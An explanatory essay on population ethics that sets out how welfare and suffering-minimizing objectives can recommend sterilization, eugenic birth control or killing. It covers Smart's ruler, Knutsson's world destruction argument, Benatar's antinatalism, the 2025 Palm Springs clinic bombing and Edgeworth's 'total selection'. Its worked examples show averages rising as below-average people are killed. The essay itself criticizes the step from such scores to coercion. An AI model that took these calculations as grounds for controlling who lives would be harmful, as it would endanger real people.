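# How Welfare and Harm-Reduction Objectives Can Recommend Coercive Control of Who Exists

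## How a welfare score depends on who is counted

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most reasoning about welfare takes a fixed group, such as the patients of a hospital, and asks how to make its members better off. This is not enough when an action also affects who is born. A government that wants less misery can treat the sick and feed the poor, or it can try to prevent the births of people whose lives it expects to be miserable, and both methods may produce the same misery figures. In the twentieth century several governments tried to control who existed, through sterilization laws, limits on births and, in Germany, mass killing, and officials often defended these policies as a matter of health or welfare. Philosophers have reached similar recommendations in theory from aims that sound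 as mild as reducing suffering or raising average happiness.

*Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2017) describes an ambiguity in the classical utilitarian goal of making the total welfare in the world as large as possible. If the population size is fixed, the total can rise only if lives get better, but if the size can change, adding people whose lives are worth living also raises the total. Arrhenius points out that major social decisions change the number and identity of future people whether or not anyone intends it, so the issue reaches well beyond family planning. Population interventions are the narrower set of actions meant to change how many people exist or which people exist.

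### Welfare levels and the zero point

A welfare level is a number that represents how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. Zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define this neutral life more precisely as one that is as good for the person living it as a life with no experiences. A life is worth living if its welfare level is above zero and not worth living if it is below.

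A welfare level measures how good a life is for the person who lives it, so what somebody costs taxpayers or contributes to her neighbours changes their welfare levels but not hers. Whether a birth would burden the public is therefore a separate question from whether the child's own life would be bad.

A person who never comes into existence has no welfare level, not even zero. Blackorby and colleagues argue that people who do not exist have no interests or preferences, so nobody gains by being created, however good the life. Someone already alive can gain or lose by living longer. A welfare score is calculated from a list of people's welfare levels, and preventing a birth leaves that list one entry shorter than it would have been.

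Comparing populations of different sizes requires an objective, which is a rule that scores outcomes and makes the one with the best score the goal. Philosophers usually separate ranking outcomes from deciding what to aim for. A population axiology only ranks populations, which may differ in size and members, from better to worse. It leaves open what anyone may do to reach the better ones. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, these populations include everyone who ever lives, from the remote past to the remote future, and not just the people alive today.

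### Four formulas

Suppose n people ever live, with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. On the total view, one population is better than another if the sum of its welfare levels is higher:

Total = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

On the average view, the better population is the one with more welfare per person:

Average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

On a critical-level view, adding a person improves an outcome only if that person's welfare exceeds some fixed level c above zero. The score subtracts c from each person's level before adding up:

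Critical-level sum = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

This equals n times the gap between the average and c. The total view would give the same score if one moved its zero point up to c, so a critical-level view is the total view with a higher threshold for a life to count in favour of the world.

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the only duty is to make the sum of suffering as small as possible. Writing s for the suffering that each person contributes, the score is

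Suffering = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

and lower is better. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, connects the idea with the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Because it tells people what to do, negative utilitarianism is already more than a ranking.

The formula also doesn't specify what each s measures. It could measure a person's life as a whole, so that s is zero for anyone whose life is worth living and, for everyone else, is how far their welfare falls below zero. Or it could measure all the suffering in a life, regardless of any happiness. Popper's phrase fits the second reading better, because the first lets pleasure outweigh pain within a single life.

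### One possible child

Suppose four people have welfare levels of 10, 8, 6 and −4. A couple could have a child whose level would be 3, and the birth would not change the other four levels. Let c be 5. For the last row of the table, suppose the child's level of 3 consists of 9 units of good experience minus 6 units of suffering, and let S be the total suffering in the other four lives.

| Score | Without the child | With the child | Better outcome |
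|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 23 | With |
| Average | 5 | 4.6 | Without |
| Critical-level sum, c = 5 | 0 | −2 | Without |
| Number of people below 5 | 1 | 2 | Without |
| Suffering, lives scored whole | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Suffering, counted inside every life | S | S + 6 | Without |

Governments use scores such as the number of people under a poverty line. The number of people below 5 is a score of the same kind, though it is not one of the four formulas.

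People who disagree about the table can still agree that the child would have a life worth living and that no one would be worse off for it. Adding her lowers the average, though, because her welfare of 3 is below the existing average of 5. Greaves finds it at least puzzling that adding such people could make things worse, when they are if anything glad to be alive and are not hurting anyone. Every formula will have some such oddity, since Arrhenius has proved that no theory satisfies all of a set of conditions that seem basic to nearly everyone.

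Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the total view's support for the birth. If supporting the child lowers the welfare of each of the other four people by one unit, the total is 19 with her and 20 without. The result also reverses if the scorer sets the threshold for a life worth living four points higher. Everyone's score then drops by 4, the child's becomes −1, and her birth lowers the total from 4 to 3. Comparisons of averages don't change, because every score drops by the same amount. The total view's verdict therefore depends heavily on where the scorer sets zero, and the scorer is usually not the person whose life is being scored.

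The formulas mostly agree that a score improves when a person whose life would fall below zero is never born. If the person at −4 had never been born, the total would be 24 instead of 20, the average 8 instead of 5, the critical-level sum 9 instead of 0, and suffering on the whole-life reading 0 instead of 4. Helping her would also improve these scores, but reaching an average of 8 with all four people in existence would take 12 more units of welfare, enough to raise her from −4 to 8. An administrator who watches only the average therefore has a standing reason to prefer that people like her not be born.

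The agreement has one strange exception, in which adding a person whose life is not worth living raises average welfare. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives the example of two people with welfare levels of 6 and −14. Their average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 raises it.

### Counting the dead, and counting one year at a time

On the average view, the right choice can depend on people it does not affect. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A single parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends those resources on the child, the parent's welfare will be 6 and the child's will be 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's welfare will be 6, the first child's 0 and the second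 child's 6.

Total welfare is 11 if the parent helps the first child and 12 if the parent has a second, so on the total view the parent should have the second child and leave the first at 0, which many people find wrong. On a critical-level view, helping the first child is better for any c above 1. On the average view, the answer depends on who else has ever lived. Suppose the only other person is Euclid, who is long dead. If his lifetime welfare was 4, the average is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when the parent has a second. If it was −10, the averages are one third and one half, so having the second child is better.

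In practice, nobody averages welfare over everyone who has ever lived, and a government's statistics cover only the people of one country in one year. This shortcut makes the score less precise and also changes what it recommends. Blackorby and colleagues observe that the average view, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below the average, as long as no one else is affected. If the four numbers above are this year's welfare levels, killing the person at −4 raises the average to 8. The person at 6 is now below average, and killing her raises it to 9. The person at 8 is then below average, and killing that person leaves only the person at 10, for an average of 10.

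Whole-life scoring blocks this, because someone who dies early is still counted, with a shorter life. If an early death cut the third person's lifetime level from 6 to 4, the average would drop from 5 to 4.5. But this protects only people whose remaining years would be good for them. If those years would be bad, an earlier death raises the person's lifetime level, and so raises the total and the average.

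### Four premises between a score and coercion

None of this arithmetic licenses anyone to force anything on anybody. An act is coercive when someone carries it out by force, threat, deception, or pressure that leaves no acceptable way to refuse. Getting from a formula to a coercive act takes four premises:

1. The score depends on who exists, so changing who exists can improve it.
2. Those with the power to do so should bring about the best-scoring outcome.
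3. No rule limits the means they may use.
4. They know the relevant facts, above all whose lives will be bad.

All four formulas satisfy the first premise. Person-affecting views are an attempt to do without it. On these views, an act can be wrong on welfare grounds only if it is worse for some particular person.

The second premise is a claim about duty, which a ranking of populations doesn't include. Mogensen makes this point about the view, related to negative utilitarianism, that some lives are so terrible that no number of happy lives could make up for adding even one of them. That view ranks populations but doesn't by itself determine what people ought to do. Greaves similarly says that even if an extra happy child would make the world better, ordinary parents aren't necessarily obliged to have the child.

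Rejecting the third premise means accepting side constraints, which are rules that forbid an act even when it would improve the score. Greaves notes that theories with side constraints still need some ranking of outcomes. So a person can accept the total view as that ranking, agree that a forced sterilization would raise total welfare, and still hold that nobody may carry it out.

The fourth premise requires predicting how life will go for a person who does not yet exist. It also requires knowing that force will produce a better result than schooling, medicine or money would, even after counting the harm the force does.

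Arguments for coercion fail at different premises in different cases. In a thought experiment the author stipulates the facts, so only the first three premises can be disputed. Historical programs relied on factual claims that were often wrong. Many supporters of sterilization assumed that people inherited poverty, vagrancy or prostitution as genetic traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Stephen Kershnar, commenting on Allen Buchanan's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, summarizes Buchanan as finding bad empirical work and a misunderstanding of rights in the intellectual case for coercive programs of this kind. These faults correspond roughly to the fourth and third premises. It matters whether both are real, because better genetics would repair the argument for a sterilization law unless the law also broke a rule about what a state may do to a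 person's body.

### Eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by controlling who has children. The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. *Eugenics and Philosophy* (Wilson, 2017) describes eugenics as a mixture of science and social movement. The Eugenics Archive, an online history of the subject, describes the method of eugenics as changing the makeup of human populations by favouring reproduction by certain kinds of people, which makes it a population intervention almost by definition.

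Historians distinguish "positive" eugenics, which encourages people with desired traits to have children, from "negative" eugenics, which discourages or prevents others from having them. The term "negative" here is unrelated to negative utilitarianism. In the United States, positive eugenics included "Fitter Family Fairs", and negative eugenics included forced sterilization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that families in the "Fitter Family Fairs" competed for prizes at county fairs, much as livestock did.

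As the fairs suggest, eugenics need not be coercive. A law that limits every couple to one child is coercive birth control but not eugenics, because it restricts numbers without selecting for traits. Eugenics becomes a welfare objective only if its supporters also claim that people with the unwanted traits live worse lives or make other people's lives worse. Some present-day philosophers defend a "liberal" eugenics in which parents choose their children's traits and the state compels nobody. They keep the aim of better births but reject the third premise.

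### From persuasion to killing

Ways of changing who is born range from posters to mass killing. In *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change*, Hickey, Rieder and Earl (2016) rank policies for lowering birth rates by their risk of coercion. Better education and health care carry the lowest risk, since they tend to lower birth rates while giving people more choices. Persuasion comes next. Singapore used slogans such as "Please stop at two", and in India a television drama about family life and population drew 60 to 90 percent of viewers. Persuasion leaves every option open without attaching rewards or penalties, but it becomes deception if it relies on false information.

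Incentives and penalties change the consequences of people's choices about having children. An incentive offers a benefit that a person is free to decline, such as cash for delaying a birth. A penalty imposes a loss, which is why *Population, climate change, and global justice* classes fines, taxes and cuts to child benefit as "harder" options than small rewards. Whether a policy counts as an incentive or a penalty depends on what people think they already have a right to. Parents who regard child benefit as theirs will experience its removal after the second child as a penalty, while a government may describe the same scheme as a reward for small families.

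Hickey and colleagues consider an offer coercive when the consequences of turning it down are severe enough to undermine a person's real freedom to refuse. By that test, the same rule can coerce some people and not others. In the 1970s, Singapore raised hospital delivery fees with each additional child and withdrew maternity leave and tax breaks from larger families. These penalties placed a heavy burden on poor mothers and their children but had little effect on the rich. The risk of coercion also grows when the money goes to someone other than the prospective parents. An official or recruiter who is paid for each sterilization has a reason to press people who would otherwise say no.

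Forced contraception, sterilization and abortion need no such test to count as coercive. They include operations on people who never gave informed consent, even if nobody held them down. Hickey and colleagues defend persuasion and incentives because they think education works too slowly to limit climate change, but they consider straightforwardly coercive measures almost always wrong.

Killing differs from all of these because it shortens the life of someone who already has a welfare level, whereas contraception and sterilization keep possible people from ever having one. But sterilization also has a victim who already exists, and leaving her loss out of the total, the average or the sum of suffering would be both a miscalculation and a moral mistake.

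## Minimizing suffering: Smart's ruler and the 2025 Palm Springs bombing

Popper argued for minimizing suffering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, his attack on totalitarian politics. He proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought ethics would be clearer if people demanded the elimination of suffering instead of the promotion of happiness. A fuller version of the passage, on the quotation site Quotewise, adds that when suffering is unavoidable, as in a food shortage, people should share it as equally as possible.

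Popper put this principle alongside two others, which amount to tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. So he was not a strict negative utilitarian, for whom reducing suffering is the only duty. The best-known objection to his principle works most easily if that principle is held without the other two.

### Smart's ruler

R. N. Smart, who usually went by his middle name, Ninian, raised the objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. Some catalogues wrongly credit the paper to his brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who published an essay with the same title in 1989.

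Smart imagines a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die of natural causes. Using the weapon prevents that suffering and causes none, so a ruler whose only duty is to reduce suffering must use it. Smart thinks this would plainly be wicked. An ordinary utilitarian can explain why, because the weapon would also prevent all the happiness those people would otherwise have had.

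Smart's smaller examples are closer to things a government might do, because they don't require the ruler's weapon, which no state has. The suffering principle implies that painless killing benefits the victim. The grief of relatives, the loss of a breadwinner and the risk of general disorder all count against it, but Smart suggests that a state could handle these with a system of licences, which could cover the killing of unwanted infants. The killing would not even have to be painless, because most people's future illness and toothache outweigh a few moments of pain from a knife.

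How far the argument reaches depends on what counts as suffering. Smart counts every toothache, however happy the life around it. If only lives that are bad as a whole count, killing someone can increase suffering. For example, a young man has had a wretched childhood worth −5 and can expect 11 units of welfare from the rest of his life, which would bring him to 6. Killing him now leaves his whole life at −5 and so adds 5 units to the suffering score. The weapon would therefore make the score worse for many of the living. But it would also prevent every bad life that would have begun in later centuries, and there would probably be far more of those. The ruler would still have to use the weapon, but now mainly to prevent births.

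Smart admits that the example does not quite work against Popper, since a ruler who blows up the world is presumably intolerant or tyrannical. He first replies that Popper's other principles are not basic, because their good effects explain them. On this view, the reason to resist even benevolent tyranny is that it leads to misery in the long run, and this reason disappears once the weapon goes off, because there is no long run. He also replies that even if the principles are basic, they conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, and that anyone who takes that duty seriously should override them.

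The point about the long run works only against someone who opposes tyranny because of its results. A person who thinks rulers have no right to dispose of their subjects' lives will object just as much when nobody is left to suffer the consequences. The claim about overriding is barely an argument, because taking a duty seriously does not mean letting it override every other duty. Someone can think it very important to relieve pain and still refuse to kill a healthy stranger to do it. Smart's case is strong against the suffering principle treated as the whole of morality, but much weaker against Popper's set of three principles.

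The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the same argument against his own view in 1955, three years before Smart. Knutsson (2017) reports that Hedenius accepted a form of consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, and believed that no amount of good could counterbalance certain evils.

### Killing everyone and replacing them

Most philosophers who use the ruler against negative utilitarianism prefer some other form of consequentialism, usually the one that Knutsson calls traditional utilitarianism. This is the total view turned into a duty. In *The World Destruction Argument*, which the journal *Inquiry* published in 2019, Knutsson lists five situations in which a utilitarian theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone. Two of them count against negative utilitarianism:

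- **Elimination.** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- **Paradise with Suffering.** The world has become a paradise, but some suffering, possibly mild and brief, would remain. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly.

The other three count against traditional utilitarianism:

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination.** If life goes on, future suffering will outweigh future happiness. Someone can painlessly kill everyone.
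- **Suboptimal Earth.** Someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater, if only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise.** The world is a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984. Knutsson complains that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's ruler. J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian would have to share Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy to become a world exploder. Knutsson points out that this is a mistake, because traditional utilitarianism would require killing everyone alive, even if they were all happy, if enough misery lay in the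 future or if happier successors were available.

A made-up example shows how the two theories differ. Suppose that everyone now alive and their descendants would have a total of 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering from now on, and that the available replacements would have 300 units of happiness and 60 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
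| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 300 | 60 | 240 |

If the choice is between leaving people alone and killing them without replacement, negative utilitarianism requires the killing and traditional utilitarianism forbids it. If the choice is between leaving people alone and killing and replacing them, negative utilitarianism forbids the killing because the replacements would suffer more in total, while traditional utilitarianism requires it because they would also be much happier.

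Knutsson concludes that traditional utilitarianism is at least as exposed to arguments of this kind. He answers the objection that traditional utilitarianism recommends killing everyone in fewer situations by saying that "fewer" has no clear meaning until somebody explains how to count possible situations. That seems right as a general reply, but we can compare the theories for a given set of options. When nobody can create replacements, as has been true of every ruler so far, negative utilitarianism recommends killing everyone if any suffering lies ahead, while traditional utilitarianism does so only if the future is bad on balance. Traditional utilitarianism is the more dangerous theory only when replacement is possible.

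Knutsson also argues that killing everyone would be less of a loss than people suppose, because most sentient beings fare badly. His evidence includes ratings of farm animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated beef cattle 6 and 2 respectively, but caged laying hens −8 and −7. But if the total welfare of all sentient life is negative and will stay negative, a traditional utilitarian has the same reason as a negative utilitarian to end that life.

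He thinks his strongest argument may be that killing to stop something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such excuse. But the injured animal benefits from its own death, and the person the officer shoots is a threat to others. Most of the ruler's victims are neither suffering unbearably nor threatening anybody. They are more like the patient in a standard objection to utilitarianism, whom a doctor kills to give her organs to five others.

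Part of the disagreement is about whether happiness exists in the sense traditional utilitarians need. Knutsson says he has never had an experience he would place above neutral, and that at the high points of his life he mainly felt relief. If nothing in life is positively good, a painless death takes nothing positive from anyone, and Elimination looks much less terrible. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently and says he does not know how to settle the matter.

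This leaves the "at least as exposed" claim unproven, but Knutsson's more modest conclusion still holds. Someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could require killing everyone can't then adopt traditional utilitarianism without explaining why killing and replacing everyone is any better.

### Two defences

Utilitarians of both kinds can answer that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. If only humans died, wild animals might take over the land, suffer in greater numbers and have no one to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures capable of suffering could evolve again. Humans might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, although they might also spread it there. Anyone with an unusual moral aim achieves more by cooperating with people who don't share it than by threatening them.

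Knutsson thinks these considerations help both theories about equally. He regards artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human ability across many fields) as one of the more feasible causes of human extinction. But he notes that such a system might then create vast numbers of sentient beings in space. A negative utilitarian should dread that outcome, while a traditional utilitarian might welcome it if the new beings were happy. Even so, Knutsson expects that a careful and peaceful approach would serve the traditional utilitarian better.

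These considerations make the ruler's calculation uncertain, but they don't give the victims any claim against the ruler. Smaller plans also involve less uncertainty. For example, whether life would evolve again is irrelevant to a licence to kill one infant. Knutsson limits his comparison to individuals and says that it would look quite different for some group agents, such as a state. States also have the laws, hospitals and police that a population policy needs.

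The other defence is indirect utilitarianism. On this view, results still determine which acts are right, but people get better results by holding to firm rules, such as the rule against killing, than by calculating case by case. Knutsson has three objections. The killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, whatever rules people followed. The best rules for a president or a dictator might include a readiness to kill everyone in special circumstances. And if calculation is ever appropriate, it is appropriate when the stakes are this high.

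These objections succeed against the ruler because Smart stipulates that the ruler knows the facts. For ordinary people, indirect reasoning holds up better than Knutsson allows. Someone convinced that killing strangers will reduce the world's suffering is far more likely to be wrong than right, and a firm rule against killing guards against that mistake.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Antinatalism is the view that creating any new sentient being is wrong. Negative utilitarianism leads directly to this view, since a child who never exists never suffers. The best-known antinatalist, the South African philosopher David Benatar, says he is not a utilitarian and argues for the view differently. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) defended four claims: that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that procreation is always wrong, that it is wrong not to abort a foetus in the earlier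 stages of pregnancy, and that it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity became extinct as a result.

His central argument compares a person's existing with that same person's never existing.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

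Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing as regards pain and no worse as regards pleasure, because there is nobody to miss it. So even a life that was delightful apart from a single pinprick would have been better not begun. He supports this asymmetry by arguing that it explains a common belief that it would be wrong to create a child who was sure to be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one.

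The entry for absent pain most needs defending. If a person who never exists loses nothing by missing out on pleasure, it is hard to see how that person gains by avoiding pain. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it shows that never existing is better.

Besides the asymmetry, Benatar also argues that even the best human lives are very poor. He lists the hunger, tiredness, irritation and minor illness of an average day, and observes that chronic pain is common while chronic pleasure does not exist. Most people rate their own lives much higher, which he attributes to optimism bias, lowered expectations and comparison with others. This kind of argument would be dangerous if an official used it, because it allows an observer to overrule people about the value of their own lives. Benatar denies that anyone may act on it in that way.

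He repeated his reasons after the Palm Springs attack, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon. He wrote that death is a serious harm, so someone who already exists cannot stop existing without being harmed, whereas never existing does not harm a possible person. He added that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves whether continuing to live is worse than dying. He thinks that having children is wrong but that the law should allow it, just as freedom of speech protects people who say things they shouldn't.

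Other philosophers doubt that Benatar is entitled to his claim about death. Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, argues that the human condition as Benatar describes it is a fate worse than death. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, reaches a similar conclusion while accepting Benatar's own account of why death is bad, that it deprives people of good things and annihilates them. Death deprives someone overall only if the rest of their life would have held more good than bad. Leak argues that if nearly all lives are as bad as Benatar believes, nearly all would have held more bad than good, so death would spare those people more than it deprived them of.

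Benatar's best reply is that optimism really improves lives. Someone whose future would otherwise be worth −20 might gain 30 from a cheerful outlook and so have a life worth continuing. Leak answers that this could help only people whose futures are just below zero, and that Benatar's description puts most people far below it.

Leak does not assess whether that description is true, and he mentions that the conclusion might give people grounds to reject antinatalism. It could equally be a reason to trust people's own view of their lives over Benatar's. Leak also sets aside what anyone should do. His conclusion concerns only how good or bad death is for the person who dies, so it does not affect Benatar's point about who has the right to decide.

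### The attack of 17 May 2025

On the morning of 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb outside American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died and four other people were hurt. According to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025), all four had left medical care by the next morning. The explosion badly damaged the clinic and left a 250-yard debris field, but it hurt no staff and destroyed no eggs or embryos. Investigators believe Bartkus tried to livestream the explosion.

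Akil Davis, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations" and had deliberately targeted the clinic. The FBI treated the bombing as terrorism. By 21 May, an FBI spokesperson had said that investigators thought antinatalism had motivated him (The Washington Times, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarizes an affidavit in a related case that attributed the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". Daniel Park, the defendant in that case, was accused of supplying materials for the bomb. He died in federal custody on 24 June (Newsday, 2025), and because Bartkus is also dead, the official account of the motive will not be tested at trial.

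Bartkus left a website and a half-hour audio recording. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the website cited negative utilitarianism by name. Bartkus called himself a promortalist and wrote that dying sooner prevents a person's future suffering and the suffering they would cause other sentient beings. The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes him describing his ultimate aim as "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". In the recording he complained that nobody had got his consent before bringing him into the world, and he described IVF as the epitome of "pro-life ideology", by which he meant any belief in favour of creating life.

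Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, developed online in the late 2000s. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, defines it as the belief that exterminating all conscious organisms is morally desirable. Writers agree less about what promortalism means. Pozzoli says that promortalists think it desirable to cease to exist but oppose harming others, whereas Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, says that they want sentient beings to die sooner "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Philosophers such as Leak use the word only for the view that death is better for a person than continued life. People described as promortalists may therefore disagree completely about killing.

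"Nihilistic" is a doubtful description of any of these views. A nihilist about values thinks nothing is good or bad, but Bartkus thought suffering was so bad that ending it justified a bombing. Benatar makes this point in his essay and adds that Bartkus rejected nihilism.

It is uncertain how much the philosophy contributed to the attack. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* reports that Bartkus had long struggled with suicidal thoughts and traced his breaking point to the recent suicide of his best friend. He also said he wanted attention for his ideas. Pozzoli finds that he copied earlier attackers by planning a livestream and using a question-and-answer format for his website, and that his reading list included texts attributed to the Sandy Hook school shooter. Very few people who think life is mostly suffering carry out attacks like this.

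Benatar wrote that the press had joined the bomber in misconstruing antinatalism, and he repeated his opposition to violence. An efilist YouTuber known as inmendham, whose videos Bartkus had recommended, denounced the bombing the next day. Reddit banned its efilism forum. The forum had prohibited violent speech, but Pozzoli found that several prominent efilists had excused violence, played it down or openly called for it, often against pregnant women. Benatar's own work contains nothing similar.

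### From "better not to be born" to violence

Someone who starts from Benatar's view of birth and ends by defending violence has to add several further claims:

1. Coming into existence harms the person who comes to exist.
2. It is therefore wrong to have children.
3. Other people may use force to prevent it.
4. Most people who are already alive would be better off dead.
5. Someone else may make that decision for them.
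6. Violence will in fact reduce suffering.

Benatar accepts the first two claims but denies that anyone may enforce them. Leak and Sullivan-Bissett think his view of life commits him to the claim that most people would be better off dead. Even if they are right, it does not follow that one person may kill another, because people can have the sole right to decide about their own lives even when they make a terrible decision.

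Strict negative utilitarianism removes all these barriers. If reducing suffering is the only duty, nobody has an independent right to have children or to stay alive, and whether to use force depends only on whether it would reduce suffering. One false belief about the effects of violence is then enough for someone who accepts the theory to conclude that violence is a duty.

At Palm Springs that belief was false. The bomber injured four people, killed himself and gave many patients and staff reason to be afraid. He destroyed no embryos, and nothing suggests that he prevented any births. A negative utilitarian can condemn the attack on those grounds, but would have to reconsider if it had prevented enough suffering. Benatar's objection that people have a right to decide for themselves would apply either way.

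## Raising average happiness: Edgeworth's plan for who should have children

The goal of maximizing happiness can also lead to control over births. In 1879 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used calculus to work out who should have children under that goal. He concluded that everyone above a certain capacity for happiness should have as many children as they can, and everyone below it should have none. He published the argument as *The Hedonical Calculus* in the journal *Mind* and reprinted it, with small changes, in his book *Mathematical Psychics* (1881).

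If his assumptions were right, this plan would raise average happiness. But Edgeworth's aim was total happiness, and the choice between average and total affects how many people his rule would exclude.

### People as engines

Edgeworth assumed that we can measure pleasure and compare it between people. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which he counted as equal whoever felt it. He took the idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow as stimuli get stronger. *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes his project as an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science, grounded in psychophysics and evolutionary biology. Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, though nobody could build one.

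Edgeworth defined a person as having more capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure from any given amount of goods and from each addition to it. He compared dividing goods among people with dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy.

His result about children depends on several further assumptions:

- Each extra amount of goods brings less extra pleasure than the one before.
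- Capacity for pleasure and capacity for work generally go together, and both rise with evolution.
- As the population grows, the supply of goods grows at a decreasing rate.
- The children of each class vary around their parents' level of capacity.
- Replacing any number of parents with an equal number of people who all have more capacity is good for the next generation and for every later one.

Edgeworth offered little evidence about who had more capacity for happiness. He reasoned that if the "higher" pleasures are the most pleasant, the people most apt to enjoy them probably have the most capacity. The economist William Thompson had objected that such differences come from education. Edgeworth answered that hardly anyone would still say so, given what was known about heredity. His scale also largely matched the social order of his day. He thought the traditional privileges "of civilised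 above savage, of birth, of talent, and of the male sex" had some utilitarian basis in "supposed differences of capacity".

### Why the rule is all or nothing

The argument for a sharp cut-off starts with a plan that lets a low-capacity class have some children while a higher-capacity class has fewer than it could. Moving some births from the lower class to the higher one, while keeping the number of births the same, in effect replaces parents who have less capacity with parents who have more. This is an improvement by the last assumption, so the original plan was not the best. The same reasoning applies until the lower class has no children or the higher class has as many as it can. Edgeworth called the result "total selection".

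Finding where the cut-off falls is harder. He gave a clear answer only for a simpler problem, in which people emigrate from an island with a fixed supply of goods. Let F be the happiness of a person exactly at the cut-off, y the goods that person uses, and c the extra happiness that one more unit of goods would bring to somebody else. The cut-off falls where

F − cy = 0

Since c and y are both positive, F is positive too. People just below the line would therefore have been happy on the island, but their share of the goods would bring other people more happiness. For example, someone who would have 5 units of happiness while using 3 units of goods has to leave if each unit of goods would bring other people 2 units of happiness, or 6 in total.

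Edgeworth could not say where the lower limit of happiness would fall when choosing the parents of future generations. He admitted that the worst-off people in the next generation might have happiness below zero, and that the happiness of some of the lower classes might be sacrificed to that of the higher. In the abstract, he was sure only that the limit lay above starvation. He thought a limit below zero would be unattainable in practice, partly because misery causes political unrest.

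Edgeworth hedged the scheme heavily, writing that the whole calculation gave "less a definite direction than a general bias". His rules would need changing in practice, for instance if the children of high-capacity parents tended to revert to a lower level. Shutting people out of family life would also make them less happy now, so nobody should sacrifice the present to the future "without the highest scientific certainty and political security". He suggested consolations for the excluded classes, including lighter work, a refuge in celibate monasteries (an idea he quoted from Galton) and emigration to "some unprogressive country".

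Edgeworth didn't explain who would stop the excluded classes from having children, or how. But whole classes are unlikely to give up parenthood because of a calculation, so it is hard to see how the rule could work without compulsion. He accepted most of the reasoning that leads from a score to coercion. He thought the greatest happiness was the end of right action, and when he asked whether the ideal society would be equal or aristocratic, he described utilitarianism as "indifferent about the means". He held back mainly for lack of knowledge, which is a weak safeguard because it fails as soon as someone in power believes the science is good enough.

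### Total or average

Edgeworth defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of

∫∫∫ dn dt dp

This adds up pleasure (p) over all people (n) and all moments (t), giving what Edgeworth called the "sum-total of pleasure". He also described the aim of the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick as the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, which equals total happiness. The phrase "greatest average happiness" appears in the book only in a list of English ideas that he thought mathematics could clarify. He criticized Jeremy Bentham's slogan, "greatest happiness of the greatest number", by comparing it to a demand for the greatest illumination with the greatest number of lamps. If fewer lamps would give more light, that demand provides no way to choose between more light and more lamps.

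The central swap in Edgeworth's argument keeps the number of people the same, so total and average happiness rise together. Someone who wanted to raise the average would therefore also arrive at a cut-off, but a higher one.

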